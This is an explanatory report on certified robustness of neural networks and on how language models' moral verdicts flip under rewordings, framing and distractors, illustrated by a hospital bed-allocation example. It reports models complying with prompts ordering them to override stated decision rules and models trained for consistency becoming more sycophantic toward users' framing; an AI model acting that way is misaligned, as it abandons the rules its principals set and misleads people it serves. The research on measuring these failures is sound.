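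In practice nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it. Cohen and colleagues first run the network on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common option. They then run it on 100,000 new copies and calculate a lower bound on that option's probability, using a procedure that sets the bound too high at most once in 1,000 runs. If the lower bound is not above one half, the method abstains and issues no certificate.

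Suppose f picks A for 900 out of 1,000 noisy copies. The lower bound is then about 0.87, and the certified radius is 0.56 instead of 0.64. With 90,000 out of 100,000, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius 0.63. Large radii require many copies even when all of them agree. With Cohen and colleagues' method, certifying a radius of four standard deviations, which is 2.0 in this example, would take about 100,000 unanimous copies.

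The certificate applies only to g, so it guarantees nothing for a hospital that keeps using f. But g is slower, because each decision requires many runs of f, and it too must abstain when no answer is clearly the most common among those runs. In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method abstained on 12 per cent of pictures when it used 100 noisy copies of each, 4 per cent with 1,000, and 1 per cent with 10,000.

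The guarantee also does not rule out abstention. Cohen and colleagues point out that an adversary could alter an input, within the certified radius, so that the noisy copies split almost evenly and the method abstains most of the time. If the hospital sent such cases to its panel of doctors, a small change in the input could suddenly switch a case from the method to the panel, as it could under any other rule for deferring.

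The noise also has to suit the type of data. Adding 0.5 to a heart rate has almost no effect, but adding it to the 0 or 1 that records consent produces a number with no clear meaning.

### Certified accuracy

Researchers usually compare methods by certified accuracy, the share of test cases that a classifier gets right and for which it has a certificate of at least a given radius. Suppose a classifier decides 90 of 100 test cases correctly and has such certificates for 70, including 5 that it gets wrong. Its certified accuracy is 65 per cent. When people disagree about the right answer, as in many ethical dilemmas, researchers can calculate only the share of cases with certificates, which here is 70 per cent.

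On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and 12 per cent at a radius of 3.0. A radius of 1.0 covers a change of one pixel from black to white, or of 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on a scale of 255. Adding more noise made larger radii possible but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. The classifier with the best result at 0.5 got 67 per cent of unaltered pictures right, and the one with the best result at 3.0 got 44 per cent.

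*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent figures. One benchmark uses image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to certify. The table gives the results for the network with the higher certified accuracy in each setting. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in 10 categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories. In the perturbation set, every colour value in the picture can change by up to the stated fraction of the full brightness range.

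| Pictures | Largest change | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% |

A change of 8/255 is about 3 per cent of the brightness range. The classifier designed to withstand it gets only 57 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right, even though there are just ten categories. A hospital would face the same trade-off if it trained its program for large certificates, because a program that reacts less to errors in the file may also react less to the patient's condition.

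Certified accuracy also depends on computing time. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each picture and ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000. A wider network for CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of 60.28 per cent at 2/255, but the verifier gave no result for another 14.33 per cent of pictures. With unlimited time, the network's certified accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28 to 74.61 per cent.

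### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The competition has run every year since 2020 and has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 16 benchmarks in the regular track, and the 2026 edition had 24. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. α,β-CROWN won in 2026 by solving 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

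The 94 per cent is a share of benchmark problems, not of the decisions made by real systems. The people who proposed the benchmarks chose problems that fit the time limits, and often removed those that were too easy. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but some of its problems allow changes to only a single pixel. The benchmark for vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models, uses two networks of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. These networks classify about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the problems allow colour values to change by at most 1/255.

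The hospital's program may be easier to certify. Another benchmark, ACAS Xu, contains 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and takes only five numbers as input. A program that estimates a patient's benefit from a few dozen measurements would be more like these networks than like an image classifier, so proving that small measurement errors would not change its decisions looks realistic.

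Verifiers have bugs, so the certificates they produce can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues list one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 for a new tool called Agate, whose developer attributes many of them to a last-minute bug. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Some benchmarks test for such errors by including problems with known answers or counterexamples that are hard to find. The organisers hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program could check.

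Rounding is another source of error. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision, and two machines can get slightly different results from the same network. Very close to the point where the decision changes, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the program the hospital runs. The competition no longer accepts a counterexample as evidence against another tool's proof if it breaks the property only when an error of 0.0001 is allowed in the output.

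### Certificates for changes of wording

Doctors' notes raise a different problem, because words don't vary continuously. Suppose a sentence has twenty words and each word has six acceptable versions, including the original. That gives 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, possible sentences. A computer that checked a million per second would need about 116 years to check them all.

Some programs don't require such a search. If a program simply added up a number for each word, an engineer could find the lowest possible total by picking the lowest of the six numbers at each position. That takes 120 look-ups and covers all 3.7 quadrillion sentences. Neural networks combine words in more complicated ways, but bound propagation can use the same idea.

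Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, did this for programs that judge whether a film review is positive or negative. Such a program first turns each word into a list of numbers, called a word vector. For each position in the list, the method takes the smallest and largest value among the permitted words, which gives a box containing all their vectors. It then computes, step by step through the network, bounds on the values that inputs in these boxes can produce. For example, when the network multiplies two numbers that are each known only to lie within a range, the smallest and largest possible products occur at combinations of the ranges' end points, so four multiplications are enough to find both.

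The boxes also contain many points that don't correspond to any word, which makes the bounds looser. Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by training the networks to keep the upper bound on their worst-case error low. They tested the networks on film reviews, and a typical review had 10³¹ permitted versions. After an adversary had chosen the worst substitutions it could find, networks trained this way classified 75 per cent of reviews correctly, compared with 8 per cent for networks with ordinary training and 35 per cent for networks whose training data included altered reviews.

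*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied bound propagation to synonyms and to changes of single characters. Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight similar words for each word, chosen using vectors that keep words with opposite meanings apart. These certificates cover only the listed substitutions, so they don't cover cases where a doctor reorders two sentences or adds a new one.

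Another approach starts from whole paraphrases. safeNLP, one of the benchmarks in Ladner and colleagues, uses sentences from people asking a chatbot whether it is human and from people asking for medical advice. Its designers generated paraphrases of each sentence, used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. A verifier then has 20 seconds per box to prove that a small network, with about 4,000 parameters, puts every point in the box in the right category.

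This proof covers the small network but not the language model that supplies its input. If a nurse wrote a paraphrase that the designers hadn't generated, the language model could map it to a point outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to verify language models themselves, including the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They allow each number in the word vectors to change by 0.001 to 0.002, which is only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token (a word or part of a word), so their certificates don't cover replacing even a single word. The bounds for the whole model also use an estimate from sampling, which they multiply by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They searched for counterexamples in 450 combinations of input and perturbation size and found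 none, which is encouraging but weaker than a proof. With a version of GPT-2 that has 355 million parameters, the method took about 45 minutes per sample.

### Statistical guarantees for language models

For large commercial language models, a proof that covers every rewording is currently infeasible. According to *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025), existing verifiers need access to a model's internals, which companies often don't allow, and lose too much precision on large models. Randomised smoothing doesn't need this access, but an earlier version of the paper, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), objects that its guarantee applies to the smoothed model, which takes orders of magnitude more computation to run, and not to the model that people use.

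Chaudhary and colleagues therefore ask how often a model behaves well instead of whether it always does. They create sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, such as one about a woman and one about a man. They add the same randomly chosen text to the beginning of each prompt in a set and have a program check the model's answers for bias. After repeating this with many random beginnings, they calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability that the model's answers to a new set will be unbiased. *Lumos* (2025) includes the same kind of test in a general framework for certifying systems that contain language models.

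The hospital could adapt this method to find out how often a rewording changes a language model's choice between two patients. It wouldn't need a program to detect bias, because it could simply check whether the model still names the same patient. The flip rate is the share of rewordings that change the choice. Suppose the hospital draws 300 rewordings at random and none changes it. If the true flip rate were q, the probability of seeing no flips would be

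(1 − q)³⁰⁰

This equals 0.05 when q is about 0.00994. If the true flip rate were 1 per cent or more, the hospital would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no flips, so it can state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. When a test series produces no flips, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) applies the same calculation to a language model's errors. No errors in 41 cases gave an upper bound of 7 per cent on the error rate, and no errors in 22 cases gave 13 per cent. The method also works when some tests fail. Three flips in 300 rewordings would give an upper bound of about 2.6 per cent. To show that the flip rate is below 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 rewordings with no flips.

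The calculation assumes that the hospital draws the rewordings independently from one fixed distribution. If it wrote ten versions of the notes and then made 30 tiny variations of each, the 300 results would tend to agree with each other, and the bound could be far too low. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) states the same assumption for its bound on how many attacks a language model fails to detect. It also uses separate sets of examples to generate prompts and to certify them. Likewise, if the hospital had adjusted the model's instructions until the old rewordings stopped causing flips, it would need new rewordings for its test.

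The bound also applies only to the distribution that the hospital sampled. If a program generated all 300 rewordings and never used abbreviations, the test gives no guarantee for a doctor who writes "SOB" for "short of breath". A result for A and B doesn't apply to other patients either. The hospital could draw a different pair of patients for each test, but it would then learn only the average flip rate, which could be low even if almost any rewording changes the choice for a few pairs.

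Even a correct bound allows many flips. If the hospital drew its 300 rewordings evenly from the 3.7 quadrillion versions of the twenty-word sentence, a flip rate just under 1 per cent would still mean that the program gives the bed to the other patient for nearly 37 trillion versions. A nurse who words the notes without thinking about the program would rarely hit on one of them, but someone who wanted the bed for patient B could keep trying wordings until one worked.

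## What tests find in language models' moral verdicts

Most researchers who test language models write several versions of a moral problem, keep the morally relevant facts the same, and count how often the model's verdict changes. Few try to prove a bound like the one the hospital could get from its 300 rewordings.

### Separating flips from noise

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because it picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Suppose the hospital gives a model the same notes on patients A and B a hundred times, and it names A 90 times and B 10 times. Two runs picked at random then disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. If answers to reworded notes differ from answers to the original notes 20 per cent of the time, the new wording explains very little of the disagreement.

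The 18 per cent is the model's self-disagreement. Subtracting it corrects the flip rate reasonably well when the model nearly always gives the same answer, but can fail in close cases. Suppose the model names A in 50 per cent of runs on the original notes and 90 per cent of runs on the reworded notes. A run on one version then disagrees with a run on the other with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. Two runs on the original notes also disagree with probability 0.5, so the subtraction gives zero, although the rewording nearly doubled A's chance of getting the bed. To find the change, the hospital would have to run each version many times and compare how often the model names A.

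### Everyday conflicts in twelve versions

The most detailed evidence comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from January to March 2025 on "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They tested four models from 2024 or 2025, namely GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Each model could blame the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

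A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote eleven variants of each post:

- Three made surface edits, such as removing a background sentence or mentioning the weather.
- Two changed what the authors call the point of view, by retelling the post as a general first-person dilemma or in the third person.
- Six added a persuasive remark, for example that the narrator's friends all agree with them.

Each model judged every original post three times, and its most common verdict served as the reference. The authors then compared the model's verdict on each variant with that reference, using 129,156 judgments in all. Overall, 12.4 per cent of the verdicts flipped.

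| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion | Self-disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All models | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

The authors conclude that surface edits have little effect beyond noise, since the 7.5 per cent flip rate lies within the 4 to 13 per cent range of self-disagreement. But the two figures measure different things. Self-disagreement is the share of posts on which three runs were not unanimous, while the flip rate compares a single new run with the most common verdict of three. If a model gives its usual verdict 95 per cent of the time, three runs will disagree about 14 per cent of the time, but a fourth will differ from their most common verdict only about 6 per cent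 of the time.

If a model gives no more than two different verdicts on any one post, the noise in a single comparison is between one third and two thirds of the published self-disagreement. For GPT-4.1, this noise is 1.3 to 2.6 per cent, well below its 7.3 per cent flip rate for surface edits. The flip rates for Claude and Qwen are also above their noise ranges, but DeepSeek's is within its range. Surface edits therefore probably change some verdicts, though only a few in every hundred.

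How often verdicts flipped varied with whom they blamed. Verdicts that blamed only the other person flipped 8.9 per cent of the time. The paper gives both 30.2 and 54.0 per cent for verdicts that blamed no one, which it identifies as the most fragile kind. Of all the flips, 58 per cent changed whether the model blamed the narrator. The narrator's status stayed the same in 72 per cent of GPT-4.1's flips but only 22 per cent of Qwen's, for example when a verdict moved from "the narrator is at fault" to "everyone is at fault".

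A model's self-disagreement on a post gives some warning of a flip. The authors ran 200 of the posts 15 times each and calculated the normalised entropy of the verdicts:

NE = −(1/log 5) · Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k, and 5 is the number of possible verdicts. The result is 0 if every run agrees and 1 if all five verdicts are equally common. A split of ten runs against five gives about 0.40. Variants flipped the verdict roughly twice as often at that level as at 0.05.

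The hospital could use the same method to find doubtful cases by running each file 15 times and sending the files with split verdicts to its panel of doctors. It would miss some fragile cases, because the correlation between entropy and flips was only 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and 0.49 for DeepSeek.

### Whether a new narrator changes the evidence

A flipped verdict counts as a failure only if the variant keeps the morally relevant facts the same. Some of the persuasive remarks clearly change those facts. For example, a narrator who admits that "this isn't the first time" adds new information that may justify a harsher verdict.

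Other remarks add almost no information about the case. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models found no one at fault. When his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him alone. Across all posts, this kind of self-defence raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

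Two reviewers checked 100 of the variants. Both found that all 100 preserved the core conflict, and both gave 94 an overall pass. They agreed less about unintended changes, which one reviewer flagged in 19 variants and the other in 8. Their reported agreement of 75 per cent implies that they disagreed on 25 variants and both flagged only one. The authors describe the disagreements as minor, such as a shift in tone or an awkwardly placed sentence.

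Retelling a story in the third person can change the evidence even if it keeps every event. A person who describes their own quarrel has a motive to leave out what makes them look bad, and a sensible reader allows for this but has less reason to when the narrator is neutral. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that their rewrites can subtly alter how much control people seem to have, how prominent their intentions are, and how close the reader feels to them, all of which may matter morally.

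But the change of narrator can't explain most of the effect. The first-person rewrites kept the narrator and still flipped 21.3 per cent of verdicts, against 27.3 per cent for the third-person ones. Both kinds of rewrite removed references to the forum, and the question and labels also changed. The models had to decide whether the narrator was "at fault" or "in the wrong" instead of "the asshole". Someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault without necessarily being an asshole, so a consistent judge could answer the two questions differently. Asking the new question about the original posts would show how much of the 24.3 per cent comes from the labels.

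### The form of the question

The researchers separately tested the effect of the question's form, using 1,200 original and altered posts. They asked for the verdict first, asked for the explanation first, or put the instructions in the system message, where developers place standing instructions. The paper's abstract gives the agreement between these structured formats as 67.6 per cent, but its appendix gives higher averages, from 70.8 per cent for DeepSeek to 77.6 per cent for Claude. By these figures, about 22 to 32 per cent of the verdicts changed with the format.

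GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models when asked the same question repeatedly, giving the same verdict all three times on 96.1 per cent of posts. Yet on 100 unaltered posts, moving the instructions to the system message changed 39 per cent of its verdicts, compared with 11 per cent of Claude's. A hospital that tested its model only by repeating questions would have missed this weakness. Wording may account for part of the change. The paper describes the instructions as identical, but the printed system-message version defines the labels more briefly.

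van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format matters more than any change to the story. Their samples make that comparison unfair. In the full collection, more than half of the reference verdicts blamed only the other person, which is the most stable verdict. The smaller sample contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, as judged by GPT-4.1, so only a quarter were of the stable kind. The models would probably have flipped more often on this sample whatever the authors had changed.

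The largest differences appeared when the models received the story without instructions. Compared with the standard format, 55 per cent of verdicts changed. The share of answers that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent, and 21 per cent of answers gave no verdict. But another model sorted these free answers into the five categories, and it agreed with two human readers on only 48 and 56 per cent of a test sample. The readers agreed with each other on 68 per cent, so some of the apparent changes must be sorting errors.

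*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which covers newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, had a milder version of the same problem. In a check of 120 hard cases, a human reader and a model called Opus agreed 87.9 per cent of the time on whether an answer contained a verdict. In the 91 answers where both found one, they always agreed on its direction.

The setting of a test can matter even more when a model compares patients. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) studied medical allocation with several models, including GPT-5-mini (2025). When GPT-5-mini judged cases in pairs, information about race raised the share of recommendations for the second patient by 45 percentage points, information about wealth by 64 and information about caregiving by 81. When it judged each case independently, the increases were 5, 2.5 and 2.5 points. A hospital therefore has to test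 its model with cases presented as doctors will present them, or it could badly misjudge how much a patient's race affects the recommendation.

Moralised wording raised GPT-5-mini's flip rate from 61 to 92 per cent for race and from 68 to 94 per cent for wealth. The other three models' flip rates changed less.

### Stories that have nothing to do with the case

Some variants leave the case unchanged and put something irrelevant before it. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 30 short texts and 30 pictures that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. One text might describe a picnic and another a foul smell. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because those could excuse someone from ordinary duties. To make the texts clearly irrelevant, they set the moral choice later than the events in the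 text.

Their main test used short scenarios with two options, including 687 with a clearly better answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. For scenarios where one option follows a moral rule and the other breaks it, they measured

p(follow) ÷ (p(follow) + p(break))

where each p is the probability that the model assigns to that option. They averaged the results over both orders of the options, so a habit of picking the first answer could not distort them.

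Unpleasant texts lowered this figure for all four models in the clear cases. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from 2024, had the largest drop, more than 30 percentage points on average compared with no text. Compared with a neutral text, the largest drop for any model was a little over 10 points, so most of Llama's drop came from adding a story of any kind, and pleasant texts lowered its score too.

A drop in average probability also doesn't show how many answers flipped. If the probability of helping fell from 0.95 to 0.65 in every scenario, the average would drop by 30 percentage points and the model's most likely answer would never change. If it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in a third of the scenarios and stayed the same in the rest, the average would still drop by 30 points, but a third of the most likely answers would flip.

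GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, was steadier. The distractors had no statistically significant effect on its judgments of 500 everyday actions or 250 posts from the Reddit forum. After an unpleasant text, Qwen3-4B was over 20 percentage points more likely to call an everyday action wrong than with no added text, and over 15 points more likely than after a neutral text.

### Cases with explicit rules

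Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, found that emotional stories had almost no effect on models' decisions. They wrote nine cases about grade appeals, loans and emergency triage, in which stated rules determine the answer. In one, a bank requires a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672, so the correct decision is to refuse. The applicant adds either a vivid story of hardship or a neutral passage of about the same length, such as one about a botanical garden.

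Researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast from 2025 and some older, smaller ones, and obtained 16,564 valid responses. Emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.4. The decision differed in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs, or 2.9 per cent, and changed in each direction about equally often. Earlier studies had found that framing affected people far more.

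The approval rate alone could hide much instability, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. In a pilot with stronger stories, the approval rate rose by only 0.6 points, but the paper reports a flip rate of 43.2 per cent. This flip rate seems more likely to come from an error in matching the answers than from real instability. Three of the nine cases call for a favourable decision, so if the cases were paired at random, even correct answers would differ with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 44 per cent.

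Stability would mean little if the models gave the same answer whatever the facts, so Chun and Elkins also changed the decisive fact, for example by raising the credit score to 700. The models then gave the correct new decision 82.2 per cent of the time.

Several differences between the two studies could explain why one found large shifts and the other almost none. Chun and Elkins compared emotional stories with neutral ones, which removes the effect of adding text, so the fair comparison is with the 10-point drop that Shaw and colleagues found, not the 30-point one. Chun and Elkins also counted decisions instead of averaging probabilities.

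Model size probably also matters. The distractor study found the largest shifts in models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In *Can We Trust Them?*, Delaflor Rodrguez, Delgado Solorzano and Toxtli put 70 ethical cases to 24 models in 25,200 queries. Larger models were generally more consistent, though changes of context still had significant effects. But size can't explain everything, because hardship stories also barely changed the decisions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B in the loan and triage cases.

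The remaining difference is the rule itself. A model can compare 672 with 680 without weighing anything, but no threshold determines whether a man should have questioned his girlfriend's tea. Chun and Elkins initially told the models to ignore personal stories, but that instruction wasn't essential. When they removed it, the emotional stories raised the approval rate by 1 point. In a separate test, they dropped the rules against considering such stories and mixed the story in with the facts, which raised the rate by 2.4 points. Neither rise was statistically significant.

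The study also included three cases without a clear answer. The average shift was 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to +7.1. In a case that depended on whether a student had made "substantial progress", the shift was 8.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to +17.9. These results are compatible with no effect and with a large one. The study therefore supports using language models to apply clear rules to emotional applicants, but offers little reassurance about using them for open moral questions.

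Even with clear rules, the stability held for stories but not for direct orders. When the prompt directly ordered the models to override the rule, seven of the eight complied, and decisions moved by 51 percentage points.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This might make their verdicts more stable, since a verdict reached by working through the facts should depend less on how they are presented.

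In *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) tested three 2024 models (LLaMA-3-8B, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3) in conversations that added pressures round by round, such as urgency or a conflict of interest. They report that responses with greater "reasoning depth" scored higher for robustness and varied less.

But they measure depth by counting how often a response contains "because", "therefore", "as a result" or "this implies". They compared responses with at most one of these phrases to responses with more, and did not make any model reason for longer. Easier questions might produce answers that are both safer and better explained. The robustness score also measures toxic language, unsafe advice and refusals, so it can't show whether a verdict stayed the same. The results tables print symbols where the averages should be, so the size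 of the difference is unknown.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva provide a better test, because they compared models with and without extended reasoning on the same 1,200 texts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three structured formats 67.8 per cent of the time without extended reasoning and 69.2 per cent with it. DeepSeek's figure was 58.6 per cent for V3 and 61.3 per cent for R1, the reasoning model built on it. If one treats the samples as independent, the margin of error for each difference is about 4 points, so neither gain is clearly distinguishable from zero.

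OpenAI's o3-mini reached 78.4 per cent, compared with 58.9 per cent for GPT-4.1. This gap is much larger, but the two models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the paper doesn't attribute the gap to reasoning.

They also looked for signs that the models had checked their own conclusions. When the reasoning contained such checks in all three formats, the verdicts agreed 37.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent when it contained none. Different models tended to check themselves on the same posts, which suggests that hard cases cause both the checking and the disagreement, so the gap doesn't show that checking makes a model less stable.

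A model's written reasoning can show how it treats irrelevant material. When Chun and Elkins gave DeepSeek R1 emotional stories, it mentioned the story in every chain of reasoning and explicitly set it aside before applying the rules. R1 and o3-mini together showed no significant shift in decisions, but the interval for the shift ran from −9.3 to +6.5 points.

There is less evidence on models from 2026. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared quick answers with longer reasoning in five model families, taking the majority verdict from three runs in each mode. Reasoning changed 1 per cent of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B. It changed verdicts less often than it changed the moral theory the models cited.

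The same study also tested the models on paraphrases. In both modes, every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs, which leaves almost no room for reasoning to improve the result. Ten pairs are also too few to establish much, since even a perfect score is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true flip rate of up to 26 per cent. These results don't show how GPT-5.5 would do on the thousands of rewritten Reddit posts.

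### Training for consistency

Developers can also try to remove the instability directly, by showing the model two versions of the same case during training and penalising it for answering them differently. Suppose the hospital's model gives patient A the bed with probability 0.7 when the notes mention "short of breath" and 0.4 when they mention "dyspnoea". The penalty is the difference, 0.3, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. The penalty is zero whenever the two probabilities match, whether at 0.55, 1 or 0, so something else in the training has to determine which patient the model should choose.

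*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) took a less direct approach, training a model to argue about moral questions and using the model's own scores of its arguments as the reward. The training method, GRPO, generates several answers to a prompt, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. After training, changes in how the options were presented flipped the model's verdicts half as often as before on MoralChoice, the collection of two-option scenarios that Shaw and colleagues also used.

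The improvement did not carry over to judging which of two arguments was better, where the same model's flip rate rose from 29.9 to 38.5 per cent. The model also became more likely to accept the user's framing, and no version of the training reduced sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The paper suggests that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to base them on the most readily available premise, which is often the one in the prompt.

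Worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect without any training. They made the original model the most consistent of all when the options changed order, but also made it accept the user's framing even more than training did. The hospital might get a program that names the same patient whichever one comes first in the notes, but still gives the bed to B because a doctor wrote a note assuming that B deserves it.

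Another option is to tell a model to apply one moral theory throughout. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) gave several models a fixed ethical stance and still found significant inconsistency between scenarios that differed only slightly. In an experiment in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), forcing a model to stick to one theory also lowered its accuracy on moral questions by 7 percentage points.

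## How a stable decision can be wrong

A program can consistently choose the wrong patient. Suppose a technician mistypes one of patient A's blood results, so the program estimates A's benefit at 0.62 when the true figure is 0.50. Patient B's estimate of 0.58 is accurate, so B should get the bed, but the program gives it to A. The hospital has a valid certificate that changes of up to 0.01 in either score can't alter this decision, so the program will make the same mistake whenever the scores stay within that range.

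A decision can also start out right but stay the same when a change in the input makes a different decision right. Researchers call this excessive invariance. Suppose the notes say that A's infection "may" respond to drugs, and A rightly gets the bed. The laboratory then finds a resistant strain, and a doctor changes "may" to "won't". A's expected benefit is now 0.20, below B's 0.58. If the designers have made the program stable under every change of a single word, it still gives A the bed.

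Rewording the notes doesn't reveal either failure. Finding the technician's error requires comparing the original decision with the right one, and finding excessive invariance requires changing a fact that matters and checking whether the decision changes too.

### Small changes that alter a picture

Much of the early evidence on excessive invariance comes from image classifiers, because people usually agree on what a picture shows. Researchers had tried for years to stop tiny pixel changes from altering a classifier's label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) argued in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that success at this could make classifiers miss changes that matter. Their extreme case is a classifier that gives every picture the same label, like the college program that rejects everyone.

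A less extreme example is a classifier that reads handwritten digits after rounding every pixel to black or white. Brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the cutoff is 0.5, so most small changes leave every pixel's rounded value the same, which makes the classifier very stable. But a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to a person can become identical if the rounding erases the 4's fainter strokes.

Jacobsen and colleagues also built a case in which a single flaw makes a classifier both too sensitive and too invariant. The classifier has to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Each point has 500 coordinates. The classifier ignores ten of them and still gets nearly 100 per cent of test points right. But an adversary can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, and the label stays the same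 when it should change. The adversary can also move a point along the outer sphere, making the ignored coordinates larger and the others smaller, until the classifier wrongly places it on the inner one. A hospital program that skipped a few lines of every file could likewise do well on ordinary cases and make both kinds of error on unusual ones.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured the problem on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 digits, their program found the most similar picture of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and then changed the original to look more like it, within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70 per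 cent of them agreed on a new digit.

| How the digit changed | Share that people read as a new digit |
|---|---|
| A small number of pixels, about 26 on average | 55% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3, by program | 21% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, by program | 37% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

They then tried these pictures on a certified classifier, whose makers had proved that it labels at least 87 per cent of the test digits correctly even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within this limit, the classifier gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but agreed with the people on only 63 per cent (the paper's introduction gives 60). On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12 per cent, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The proof was mathematically correct, but the changes it covered included some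 that turn one digit into another, so that the original label is no longer right.

An ordinary classifier with no protection agreed with people 51 per cent of the time on digits that they read differently after a programmed change of up to 0.4, compared with 8 to 27 per cent for five classifiers designed for stability. These rates are based on a few dozen pictures, and some of the five were designed for other kinds of change. Still, the unprotected classifier also did better on the other two sets of programmed changes. Lowering the limit helped only partly, since classifiers trained to withstand changes of less than 0.1 were still more prone to excessive invariance than the unprotected one.

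### Why a better measure is hard to find

Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to the similarity measure. They call a measure aligned if, for any given input, all inputs with the same right answer are closer to it than any input with a different right answer. Counting changed words fails this test, because dropping the "not" from the refusal changes fewer words than many harmless paraphrases do. A guarantee that covers those paraphrases therefore also covers the dropped "not", where the program's answer should change. If the guarantee is narrowed to exclude the dropped "not", the program may change its answer on a harmless paraphrase.

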